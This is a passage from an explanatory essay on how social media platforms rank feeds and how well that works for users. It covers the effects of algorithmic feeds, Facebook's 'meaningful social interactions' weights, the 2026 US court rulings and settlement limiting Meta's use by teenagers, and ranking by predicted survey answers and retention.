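Switching the algorithm on moved opinions by more than twice the usual limit of 0.05. For example, 25% of users who switched from the chronological feed called the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on it. Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. Based on the published estimates, an asymmetry this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

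Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people followed. Of those who switched to the algorithmic feed, 11.7% ended up following conservative accounts, against 8.0% of those who did not switch. The switchers' chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Someone who later turns the algorithm off keeps these follows, so it still affects what they see. If this explanation is right, experiments like the one on Facebook in 2020 underestimate the past effects of ranking, because both groups had already been exposed to it.

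Alternatively, people who choose a chronological feed may be easier to influence. The asymmetry persists after reweighting the sample for age, education and similar characteristics, but nobody measured personality.

A move towards conservative opinions is not in itself a harm, and the experiment detected no change in well-being. The result also cannot be attributed to engagement ranking alone, because X's algorithm may reflect its owner's preferences. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, and Democrats were largely unaffected. The experiment does show that a feed can change what people think about the news without changing the standard measures of polarisation.

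Researchers can change those measures by ranking feeds with that aim. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an experiment that did so by re-ranking the X feeds of 1,256 Americans, and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) found a significant effect on polarisation among 9,386 users.

Leaving a platform has clearer effects than changing its feed. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Their well-being rose and their political polarisation fell, but they knew less about the news. This is weak evidence about ranking, because participants lost the rest of Facebook along with the feed. They also gained free time, and spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone.

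### What averages over users miss

The average effect of a ranking change can be close to zero even when a few people are badly affected. Suppose a change lowers the well-being of 2% of users by half a standard deviation and does not affect the rest. The average falls by 0.01 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 157,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If researchers knew which users were vulnerable and tested only them, 63 per group would be enough.

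Cunningham and colleagues note that diet videos may be fine for most people but harmful to someone with an eating disorder. Several platforms said that the effects of ranking changes often differ greatly between countries, age groups, or heavy and light users, while others said that most changes have similar proportional effects on everybody. Even when the proportional effect is the same, a 10% change matters much more to someone who sees 50 harmful posts a week than to someone who sees one. YouTube has therefore tried to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5% of users most exposed to it, rather than the average amount seen by all users.

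Internal research on teenagers is often cited here, but it is a different kind of evidence. The Christian Science Monitor's *Does Facebook reward outrage* quotes a company document's claim that its platforms "make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls". The figure comes from girls' self-reports. In notes added to its Instagram research before releasing it, Facebook said that the work was meant to reveal users' perceptions and did not measure cause and effect. That is a fair description of a survey, but it means the survey also can't show that Instagram was harmless to these girls.

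Ordinary experiments miss other effects because users influence one another. If one person in a hundred gets a chronological feed, the posts in it still come from people who write for an engagement-ranked audience, and friends still choose what to reshare from their own ranked feeds. The experiment measures what happens when one person's feed changes, whereas a law or a company-wide launch would change everybody's.

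*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates giving every user a chronological feed of posts from accounts they had retweeted in the previous month. Users made 1.5 fewer retweets on average, but engagement rose in about a third of the months studied, so a real experiment that ran for only a month or two could get the direction of the effect wrong. The simulation doesn't measure well-being or polarisation, so whether either would change more if everyone switched is still unknown.

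Learning how creators adapt requires asking them what they changed or comparing their posts before and after a launch. Facebook did some of this after 2018.

### Meaningful Social Interactions

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe two motives in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said publicly that interacting with friends and family was better for people than passively watching videos, and that he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. Internally, staff also feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook, because comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017.

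Staff had just over a month to choose the weights. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the same leak, says that they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also looked at experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post. The weights therefore partly measured how well a kind of feedback kept people posting, which is not the same as how meaningful it was. These were the points for the first half of 2018:

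| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give slightly different figures for event replies. The formula then multiplied the points by a number based on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A comment counted as significant if it had roughly five or more different words, so "You should be ashamed of yourselves" would qualify and earn 9 points between strangers.

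In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that its new ranking rewarded divisive posts. He pointed to a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all the comments were long enough, the ranking gave them the same weight as 480,000 likes between people with the same relationships. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had a commercial reason to complain, since its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year.

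Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously. A November 2018 memo reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same pattern held in an analysis of 13 other popular publishers and sites. Researchers also noted that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

The strongest evidence that creators changed their behaviour came from political parties. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their own negative campaigns, and nobody compared them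 with parties unaffected by the change. Still, several parties in different countries described the same incentive, which is what we would expect from the weights.

Hagey and Horwitz cite an outside figure that is less persuasive. Insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and society rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017. The clashes could explain much of the increase.

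In the short term, MSI slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. The Journal reports that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to an internal note quoted by CNN, people spent more time looking at their feeds. Both could be true if people spent less time elsewhere on Facebook.

The results for users were mixed. According to one memo, posts from close friends and relatives were more trustworthy, and people found them more meaningful. But in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. The survey of 100,000 people found no gain in well-being, the public reason for the change.

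MSI also became a worse proxy for retention. By April 2018, optimising for it was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones, and by September Facebook had identified 11 countries where it balanced MSI with more video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased sessions effectively.

### Fixes that cost engagement

Some of the proposed remedies concerned "downstream MSI", a term that raised a post's score if people further down a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it. Facebook reduced this term for posts about civic issues and health in the spring of 2020, after tests showed that doing so reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other posts. According to her memo about their meeting, Zuckerberg was open to testing this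 but did not think Facebook could apply it broadly. She reported his condition as "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

This is a guardrail on engagement, and because it uses MSI, a successful fix can register as a loss. Suppose a post attracts 100 long comments between strangers, 40 of them insults, and earns 900 points. If Facebook shows the post to fewer people who would insult each other and the 40 insults disappear, MSI falls by 360 points, or 40%, although nobody has lost a meaningful conversation.

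Facebook later corrected part of this. In autumn 2020 it planned to stop counting deleted and single-character comments. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, a directory of the leaked documents by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists another document whose title concerns filtering bullying and engagement bait out of the metric.

Facebook's archived post *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* describes a planned one-month test of stronger measures in countries at risk of violence, with 1% of users in each of three test groups and 1% in a control group. One version would slow posts that were spreading quickly through reshares, another would demote reshares of reshares, and the third would remove downstream MSI from all posts. The team favoured removing it from all posts, rather than only civic ones, because its classifier missed many civic posts in these countries. It planned to measure inflammatory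 content and misinformation, but also "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions". The post gives no results, so it shows only that engagement was among the criteria, even for tools meant for a crisis.

Facebook's demotion of objectionable posts is the clearest case of a guardrail changing a remedy. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that a team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, then demoted those posts. Objectionable content became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. In a second test, the team demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. Users saw more objectionable posts than in the first test, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook launched that version. The guardrail limited the remedy to a level that did not reduce sessions.

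Neither newspaper reports how far engagement fell or would have fallen, so outsiders can't tell whether executives were refusing to give up a hundredth of a per cent of visits or several per cent. A short-term fall in sessions also doesn't establish the long-term effect, as the reversal in Facebook's two-year holdout showed.

Political concerns, as well as engagement, reportedly led Facebook to drop or limit some proposals. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, report that documents point to political worries, though Facebook denied withholding changes because of their effect on any one party. Roose and colleagues describe a classifier for "hate bait", posts that provoke floods of hateful comments. They report that Facebook used it only on groups after its policy staff found that using it on pages would mainly affect right-wing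 publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, disputed that account and said that publishers could have suffered unfairly for other people's comments.

TIME describes a plan from April 2020 to demote pages that used "manufactured virality" to spread their posts. These pages accounted for 64% of views of misinformation from pages but only 19% of all page views, so the share of their views that went to misinformation was about 7.6 times that of other pages. After feedback from Zuckerberg, staff moved to projects with a "clearer integrity impact". That stated reason does not concern engagement, although the documents may not record every consideration.

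Facebook generally replied that critics attributed too much to one formula. Its spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because the feed had already considered likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested several versions before launch. Another spokesman, Joe Osborne, said that Facebook never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. His statement is compatible with the reported cases, since a metric can be decisive without being the only one considered.

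Zuckerberg accused the press of using leaked documents selectively to give a false impression. The documents do come from a collection that former employee Frances Haugen took with her. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* also cites a former integrity worker who thinks outsiders easily misread the company's internal posts. An employee's memo is good evidence of what that employee believed and measured, but weaker evidence of why an executive made a decision.

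Some fixes did not reduce engagement. According to Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Facebook began in 2017 to give every reaction emoji, including the angry face, five points for every one given to a like. It later cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points, and in the autumn of 2020 to zero. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising the Washington Post's reporting, says that users then saw less misinformation and were just as active as before. A minimum engagement requirement would therefore not have prevented the change, so it cannot explain why the change took three years. Measurement was not the only consideration in choosing the final weight, since a planning document quoted by Metz shows that staff asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

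In August 2021, Facebook moved away from using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts, nearly a year and a half after Zuckerberg had declined to apply a similar change broadly. Lars Backstrom, the vice president responsible, said the company now thought the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects.

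## Limits on use set by courts and regulators

Facebook chose its own guardrails and could drop them at any time. In 2026, courts in the United States began to impose a different kind of limit on its parent company by capping how long each person under 18 may use its apps. The ranking system can still maximise the same score for these users, but only for a limited number of minutes.

The first two decisions were jury verdicts in March, and neither required a change to a feed. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million.

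### What the New Mexico judge ordered and refused

After a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court ruled on August 6 that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay $567 million to repair the harm. His *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) limits users under 18 to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram. Meta must also hide like counts from them by default, and stop most push notifications at night and during school hours.

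The state had also asked for changes to the recommendation algorithms. Biedscheid accepted that these can create harmful feedback loops, and that together with autoplay and infinite scroll they encourage addictive use, but he did not order any changes to their design. He found the state's requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and compared them to putting a factory into receivership to reduce its pollution. He also thought that granting them would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Another reason he gave, both for this decision and for leaving autoplay and infinite scroll alone, was that Meta's competitors use the same features and were not parties to the case.

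His demand for something measurable favours time limits. A court can check hours of use against Meta's records, but it has no comparable way to check whether a feed has become less harmful. Similarly, platforms rank by engagement because they can measure it.

The order does bar Meta from recommending a minor's account to adults who aren't connected to that account. The ban applies to every list of suggested accounts, even if Meta loses engagement as a result. An internal Meta document from 2019 had reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers.

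Other courts may disagree with Biedscheid about the law. The day before his ruling, a federal judge in a case about a California law held that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). In April, the highest court in Massachusetts had ruled that Section 230 does not bar the state's claims about Meta's design.

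Meta said it would appeal the New Mexico order, as the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026) reports. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects appeals to take "months, if not years", according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). The obligations last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

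### Meta's settlement with the states

On August 26, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, less than ten days into a trial in Oakland, California. It admitted no wrongdoing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, as Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports. These are the main terms for users under 18:

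| Term | Requirement | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram | Yes, unless a parent lifts it |
| Night block | No access from midnight to 6 a.m., except to messages and settings | Yes, unless a parent changes it |
| Notifications | Mostly muted from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and in school hours | Yes |
| Reminders | After 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes a day | Yes |
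| Like counts | Hidden | Yes, unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Chronological home feed | Only posts from friends and followed accounts | No |
| Autoplay | Can be turned off | No |

Meta has four months for the chronological feed, six for most other terms and a year for the main age checks, according to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026). The two-hour limit is therefore due by late February 2027.

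The settlement does not require Meta to give up personalised recommendations, Anadolu Agency notes. Meta must offer the chronological feed to each new teenage user and repeat the offer every 90 days, without preselecting either answer. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University expects little from this option, because few people change default settings and it covers only the home feed. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that she thinks users should instead be able to choose the topics and people that shape their recommendations.

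One provision affects the ranking itself by requiring Meta to keep interrupting repeated exposure to subjects such as dieting, muscular physiques and emotional distress. A long run of such posts may be harmful even if a single post is not. Meta says it already does this on Instagram.

The reminders have a poor record. Very few teenagers used Instagram's "take a break" prompt when it was optional. Meta turned it on by default for them in 2024, but they could still swipe it away, according to The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff*. The "sleep reminder" campaign that Luo studied on another platform even increased late-night use.

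An outside auditor will have access to Meta's staff and internal data and will report on its compliance for five years. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Jeff Allen, who studied troll farms at Facebook, said the states will apparently have to keep the full reports confidential. The public will get a summary.

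News reports put the cost of Meta's settlement at either $17.1 billion or $18 billion, mainly because only some include Texas. The multistate agreement totals $17.21 billion, according to PPC Land: $16.68 billion in ten annual payments, $459 million to settle separate privacy claims and $75 million for the states' legal costs. New Jersey's attorney general announced "up to $17.1 billion". Texas settled separately for about $1 billion, according to Platformer, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) gives about $18 billion for the two deals together. Meta owes about $5 billion of this only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube become subject to similar limits and the most profitable of them has to make similar payments.

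An appeal is unlikely because both sides agreed to the settlement. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson it isn't clear that anyone else, even a user affected by the terms, could challenge it in court. Lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue. In October, Meta settled with two teenagers whose cases were about to go to trial in Los Angeles, which left Snap as the only defendant there.

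### How a ceiling on time changes the ranking

The two-hour limit on Meta's apps would not constrain most teenagers, but the midnight block would affect far more of them. Parenting Patch's *Will Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Actually Protect Teens?* describes a research letter in the medical journal JAMA that applied the new rules to the phone records of 1,803 young Android users from 2020 to 2025. The two-hour limit would have affected 7.7% of them, since Meta's apps took up only about a fifth of their social media time. If the limit had covered all five platforms in the study, it would have affected 63.1%. The midnight block would have affected 77.8% of those who used Meta's apps. Two of the researchers have been expert witnesses in social media lawsuits, though the figures come from recorded phone use.

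New Mexico's limit is looser than the settlement's because it averages three hours a day and applies to the month as a whole. A teenager who spends two hours on Instagram on each of 22 weekdays and five hours on each of eight weekend days uses 84 hours, which the order allows. The settlement's daily limit would reduce that to 60 hours.

When the ceiling binds, Meta can't gain by holding a teenager's attention for longer that day. It can still gain by earning more from each minute. Suppose it could show the same teenager either of two feeds:

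| Feed | Minutes per day without a limit | Revenue per minute | Revenue without a limit | Revenue with a two-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 1.0 cent | $1.80 | $1.20 |
| B | 130 | 1.2 cents | $1.56 | $1.44 |

Feed A brings in more money than feed B when use is unlimited, but feed B brings in more under the limit because it earns more per minute. It might do so because it has better posts, but it might equally have more advertisements or more posts that start arguments, and the limit favors it in each case.

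With feed B, the ceiling's Lagrange multiplier is 1.2 cents per minute, which is what Meta would earn from one more minute or from a minute that doesn't count towards the limit. Under the settlement, time spent messaging or watching videos of at least 22 minutes doesn't count. If a 25-minute video brings in 15 cents, feed B would earn twice as much in the same time. But a teenager can watch the video in addition to two hours of feed B, so Meta has a reason to promote it.

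The agreement closes part of this gap. Meta may not suggest long videos or messaging when a teenager reaches the limit. Videos padded with silence or a still image don't count as long videos, and neither do compilations of short clips. PPC Land still sees the exemption as an incentive to move teenagers towards longer videos. That could be an improvement if they prefer a good documentary to many short clips, but it would not necessarily reduce their total time on the apps.

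### False ages and extra accounts

The time limit works only if Meta knows who is under 18. The settlement caps the share of teenagers whom Meta's age checks may mistake for adults. For commercial methods, the cap is 3% at ages 13 to 15 and 10% at ages 16 and 17. Meta's own methods may start at 7% and 14% but must reach 5% and 10% within two years. The caps take effect about six months after the time limit, so Meta will at first enforce the limit without them.

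An average of 10% could also hide a higher rate among heavy users, who have the most reason to pass as adults. They can try more than once, although the settlement allows at most six attempts per method over two years. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of passing a 16-year-old off as an adult, at least one of six would succeed 47% of the time:

1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47

The true figure is probably lower, since a method that is right about a face once will tend to be right about it again. Meta must also treat users as teenagers if it hasn't assessed their age within 14 days, or if they refuse a further check. This makes it harder to get an adult account with a false birthday, but it also means more checks for adults.

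Teenagers could also get around the limit with extra accounts. A teenager's linked accounts share the same two hours, and Meta must use device identifiers, phone numbers and email addresses to search for unlinked accounts that seem to belong to the same person. A teenager with a borrowed phone and a new email address would be harder to find. PPC Land reports numerical targets for errors about age, but for account matching it reports only that Meta must improve its models and give the auditor data on how well they work. Meta loses revenue whenever it finds a match, so enforcement depends heavily on the auditor.

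In New Mexico, Biedscheid called age verification the key to making the platforms safe, but concluded that a federal privacy law barred him from ordering Meta to collect data from children to check their ages. He instead adopted weaker measures that Meta had proposed, which he described as "far from ideal or sufficient".

### The same content for less time

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the Oakland trial, objects that the settlement lets Meta define harm and does not change what the company delivers to teenagers. He compares it to allowing someone two hours of cigarettes a day. The Knight-Georgetown Institute similarly says the settlement leaves the algorithmic feed "largely untouched", even though the feed will shape what teenagers see in the time they have.

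The strength of this objection depends on the kind of harm. A two-hour limit does little to stop a teenager from meeting a predator or seeing posts that encourage self-harm, since either can happen within the first ten minutes. But a limit can reduce lost sleep or lost time even when the content stays the same.

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, an impulsive "system 1" keeps people watching after they have had enough. The table uses the same numbers as before but adds a limit that ends every session after three items.

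| Moreishness | Items, no limit | Net benefit, no limit | Items, limit of three | Net benefit, limit of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 0 (the user stops visiting) | 0 | 3 | 2.25 |

Without a limit, a platform that maximises session length chooses a moreishness of 0.8, and the user gains nothing. With the limit, users keep visiting however moreish the content is, so the platform makes it as moreish as possible. The content gets worse in this respect, but the user still gets a benefit of 2.25. People who would have stopped on their own lose a little, because the limit sometimes cuts them off too early.

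This result depends on people spending the time they save on something better. But in its announcement of the settlement, Meta (2026) says that teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another", and calls on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same rules. The JAMA figures support its point that a limit on Meta alone covers only a small part of teenagers' use. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all become bound by equivalent rules, Meta's limit will fall to one hour per app, and its night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

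Meta says it will keep its current content standards for teenagers, which are based partly on film ratings. It denies designing its platforms to addict young people.

### The European Union's proceedings

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act, is challenging the apps' design more directly. On July 10, 2026, it issued preliminary findings that Facebook and Instagram break this law through addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommender systems. The American settlement mutes many notifications and lets teenagers turn off autoplay and the personalised home feed, but it does not change infinite scroll.

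In separate preliminary findings in April, the Commission said Meta had failed to keep children under 13 off the two platforms. Breaches can lead to fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land's chronology of the disputes, which covers events up to late August, lists no final decision in either case. If the Commission upholds its finding on recommender systems, Meta may have to change how it ranks content in Europe. Neither the New Mexico order nor the settlement requires such a change in the United States.

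## Replacing engagement proxies with surveys and long-run outcomes

A limit on hours leaves the ranking score unchanged. A platform can also keep maximising a single score but change what it measures. The score could predict what users would say about a post in a survey, or how likely the post is to bring them back next week. Clicks and likes then matter only as far as they help predict the new target, so the platform has less need for floors on them.

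### Predicting survey answers

To rank by survey answers, a platform asks a random sample of users about single items, trains a model to predict the answer for every user and item, and adds the prediction to the value model. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used such surveys. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, give TikTok's version of the score:

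score = w₁ × P(answer 1) + w₂ × P(answer 2) + … + other terms

In one survey, TikTok asks users whether they liked a video they have just watched. In another, it asks whether a video is suitable for the platform and, if not, what is wrong with it.

The people who answer a survey are not a random group, even when the platform randomly chooses whom to ask. Suppose TikTok surveys 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users. 100 heavy users answer, of whom 80 are satisfied, and 20 light users answer, of whom 8 are satisfied. The raw satisfaction rate is 88 out of 120, or 73%. Yu and colleagues correct for this by predicting each user's chance of answering and weighting each answer by one divided by that chance. Each heavy user's answer then counts 10 times and each light user's 50 times, which lowers the rate to 60%. The correction works only if the light users who answer resemble those who don't.

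After TikTok launched the model, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. The effect on retention is harder to detect, and one improvement to the model's design raised long-term retention by 0.01%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some users may answer surveys at random.

### Meta's two survey models

In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention, although several platforms told them it could. Meta has since published results for two models.

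In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked users of a large video feed how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". The survey appeared at random after videos, including ones that users had skipped. It received 63,708 answers from 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. Separate samples of users answered two older questions, on whether a video was worth their time and how well it matched their interests.

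The team then predicted whether each person would watch videos the next day, once using their answer and once without it. The model already had a lot of data on their past behaviour.

| Answer added to the model | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return for more like this | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
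| Matches your interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Part of that difference may come from users rather than videos, because a devoted user might answer "very likely" after almost any video. Such answers would help predict who comes back, but they wouldn't help rank videos, since a ranking compares videos for the same user.

The live system also has to use predicted survey answers, because almost nobody has answered a survey about the video in question. A simple model calculates these predictions from data such as predicted likes, past viewing and negative feedback, so they add no new information about the user. The survey changes how much each existing signal counts, much as a new set of weights would.

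If p is the predicted probability of a positive answer, the system changes the original score as follows:

- if p is above 0.76, it adds a fixed bonus, α;
- if p is below 0.38, it subtracts β × (0.38 − p);
- otherwise it leaves the score alone.

With α at 0.1 and β at 0.5, a video with an original score of 1 rises to 1.10 if p is 0.80 and falls to 0.90 if p is 0.18. Bakhshi and colleagues chose the thresholds so that about 80% of boosts and 60% of demotions would be correct. Roughly two in five demotions may therefore affect videos the user would have rated well.

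They tested the system live for 14 days. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Metric | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% (±0.026) |
| Like rate | +0.169% (±0.100) |
| Skip rate | −0.188% (±0.085) |
| Reported content | −1.36% (±0.11) |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% (±1.3) |

The paper labels these figures both as percentages and as percentage points, but only a percentage makes sense for sessions per user. The fall in complaints is much clearer than the rise in sessions, which could be as small as 0.004%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks is too short to establish a longer-run benefit to users.

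Meta's other model, which it described in January 2026, ranks Facebook Reels by how well users say a video matches their interests. A small extra layer converts the main ranking model's predictions into a predicted survey answer, which Meta uses both to find candidate videos and to rank them. According to the surveys, 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules identified as interesting to a user really were. The new model raised this to 63.2%.

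In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. The change in ratings is the least surprising result, because the system had learned to raise answers to the same survey. Meta also reports that retention improved, but doesn't give a figure or say how long the test ran.

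That result seems to conflict with the earlier table, in which answers about interests hardly helped to predict who would return. Both findings could be right, because a feed in which most videos match people's interests may bring more of them back even if a single match does little to predict whether someone will return the next day.

### Weak predictions and convenient questions

One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predicted survey answers typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with real ones, which means they account for only about 4% of the variation in answers. If both follow a normal distribution, the post with the higher prediction gets the better answer in about 56% of random pairs. Ranking by these predictions can still help because the system chooses from many posts. Real answers for the top 10% of posts by prediction would average 0.35 standard deviations above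 the mean for all posts.

More survey answers would help, especially because several platforms found that the same model worked better for some subjects and users than for others. But some of the variation is noise in the answers, which no model can predict.

The wording of survey questions and answers also affects the results. Workshop participants often got different results when they asked users whether a post made them angry than when they asked whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales, most people choose four or five. To address this, YouTube has offered one negative option, "not good", and four positive ones that run up to "absolutely outstanding".

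A platform that wants to demote a controversial kind of post can also exploit this sensitivity by trying different questions until it finds a harmless-sounding one that users answer unfavourably for those posts. Facebook's "good for the world" question may be an example, since an internal document describes it as "meant to support demotion models". Facebook reportedly selected the question because its answers agreed with other measures of misinformation, so those answers are not independent evidence that the measures are right, though the demotions may have been justified.

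Predicted survey answers can still improve a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook included predicted answers to its "worth your time" question when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how total views of political posts changed, so the fall may be partly due to Facebook showing fewer of these posts. Answers to this question did not help Bakhshi and colleagues predict next-day retention, so a survey that helps reduce misinformation may do little to keep users.

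### Negative feedback

Users also volunteer opinions by hiding or disliking posts. These signals are rare. Facebook found in 2022 that people used about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. Users can also abuse these signals, as false reports show, so some platforms cap how much they can affect a post.

Facebook trained a model to predict dislikes from small signals, such as a click on the X in the corner of a post, and used it in ranking. More users then said posts were worth their time (+3.3%), helped them understand political issues (+3.9%) and led to useful political discussions (+4.3%). "Viral inflammatory content" became 8% to 10% less common. This is better evidence than a rise in Reels ratings, because the model learned from clicks on the X, not from the surveys Facebook used to judge it.

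### Giving earlier items credit for a return visit

When a platform ranks by retention, it is hard to know which of the many posts a user saw deserve credit for the next visit. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai et al., 2023) describes a system at Kuaishou that uses reinforcement learning to minimise the total time between a user's sessions. The system learns from whole sequences of recommendations. If a certain kind of choice tends to come before quick returns, the system makes that choice more often, without having to identify which video mattered in any one session. Retention rose significantly in live tests, and Kuaishou adopted the system.

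Pinterest instead looks for a visible link between an item and a later visit. Its users save images and videos, called Pins, to their own profiles. When someone goes back to a saved Pin, Pinterest can credit that visit to the recommendation that led to the save. Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025), in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, count a revisit if the user sees the Pin on their profile the same day or taps on it there within about a week. They add a term to the ranking score:

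score = other terms + w × P(save) + 1.27w × P(save and revisit)

A revisit in this sense requires a save, so a Pin that the user saves and revisits is worth 2.27 times as much as one they only save. With w = 1, a Pin with a 10% chance of a save and a 2% chance of a save and revisit gets 0.125 from these two terms. A Pin with chances of 9% and 5% gets 0.154 and ranks higher, although users are less likely to save it.

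Pinterest tested this from April to June 2025 with about 12 million users in each group. The number of active users rose by about 0.1%, taps on saved Pins within a week by 1.18% and total time spent by 0.39%. The experiment shows that the new ranking brought people back more often, but not that revisits were the reason, because saves also rose by 0.94% and the new model had extra data on how often people had revisited each Pin.

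The link between revisits and value also varies by subject. Pinterest users save many Pins about health, parenting and crafts but revisit relatively few of them. Someone who saves an exercise and then does it every morning from memory benefits from the Pin without revisiting it. In the test, saves rose most for subjects with high predicted revisits, such as beauty and architecture, and tended to fall for health and finance.

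Another approach, tried on Facebook Reels, uses the peak–end rule from psychology, according to which people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. In a session of 40 short videos, most leave no impression, so a model that treats all 40 as possible reasons for the next visit learns mostly from noise. The Reels method picks out the moments people are most likely to remember, trains a retention model on those, and adds its predictions to the ranking score. The peak–end rule worked better than the other psychological rules the researchers tried. In a large, long-running experiment, daily users and sessions rose significantly, and the researchers estimated that the gain was worth about $555 million a year in revenue.

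### Learning the weights

A platform can leave the predictions in its value model alone and learn the weights from retention. It treats each set of weights as a choice, tries different sets on randomly chosen users, and keeps the one that brings people back most often. Here is an invented test of three weights for sharing:

| Weight on sharing | Average days active in a month | 95% margin of error | Lower limit |
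|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.00 | ±0.02 | 13.98 |
| 5 (current) | 14.02 | ±0.01 | 14.01 |
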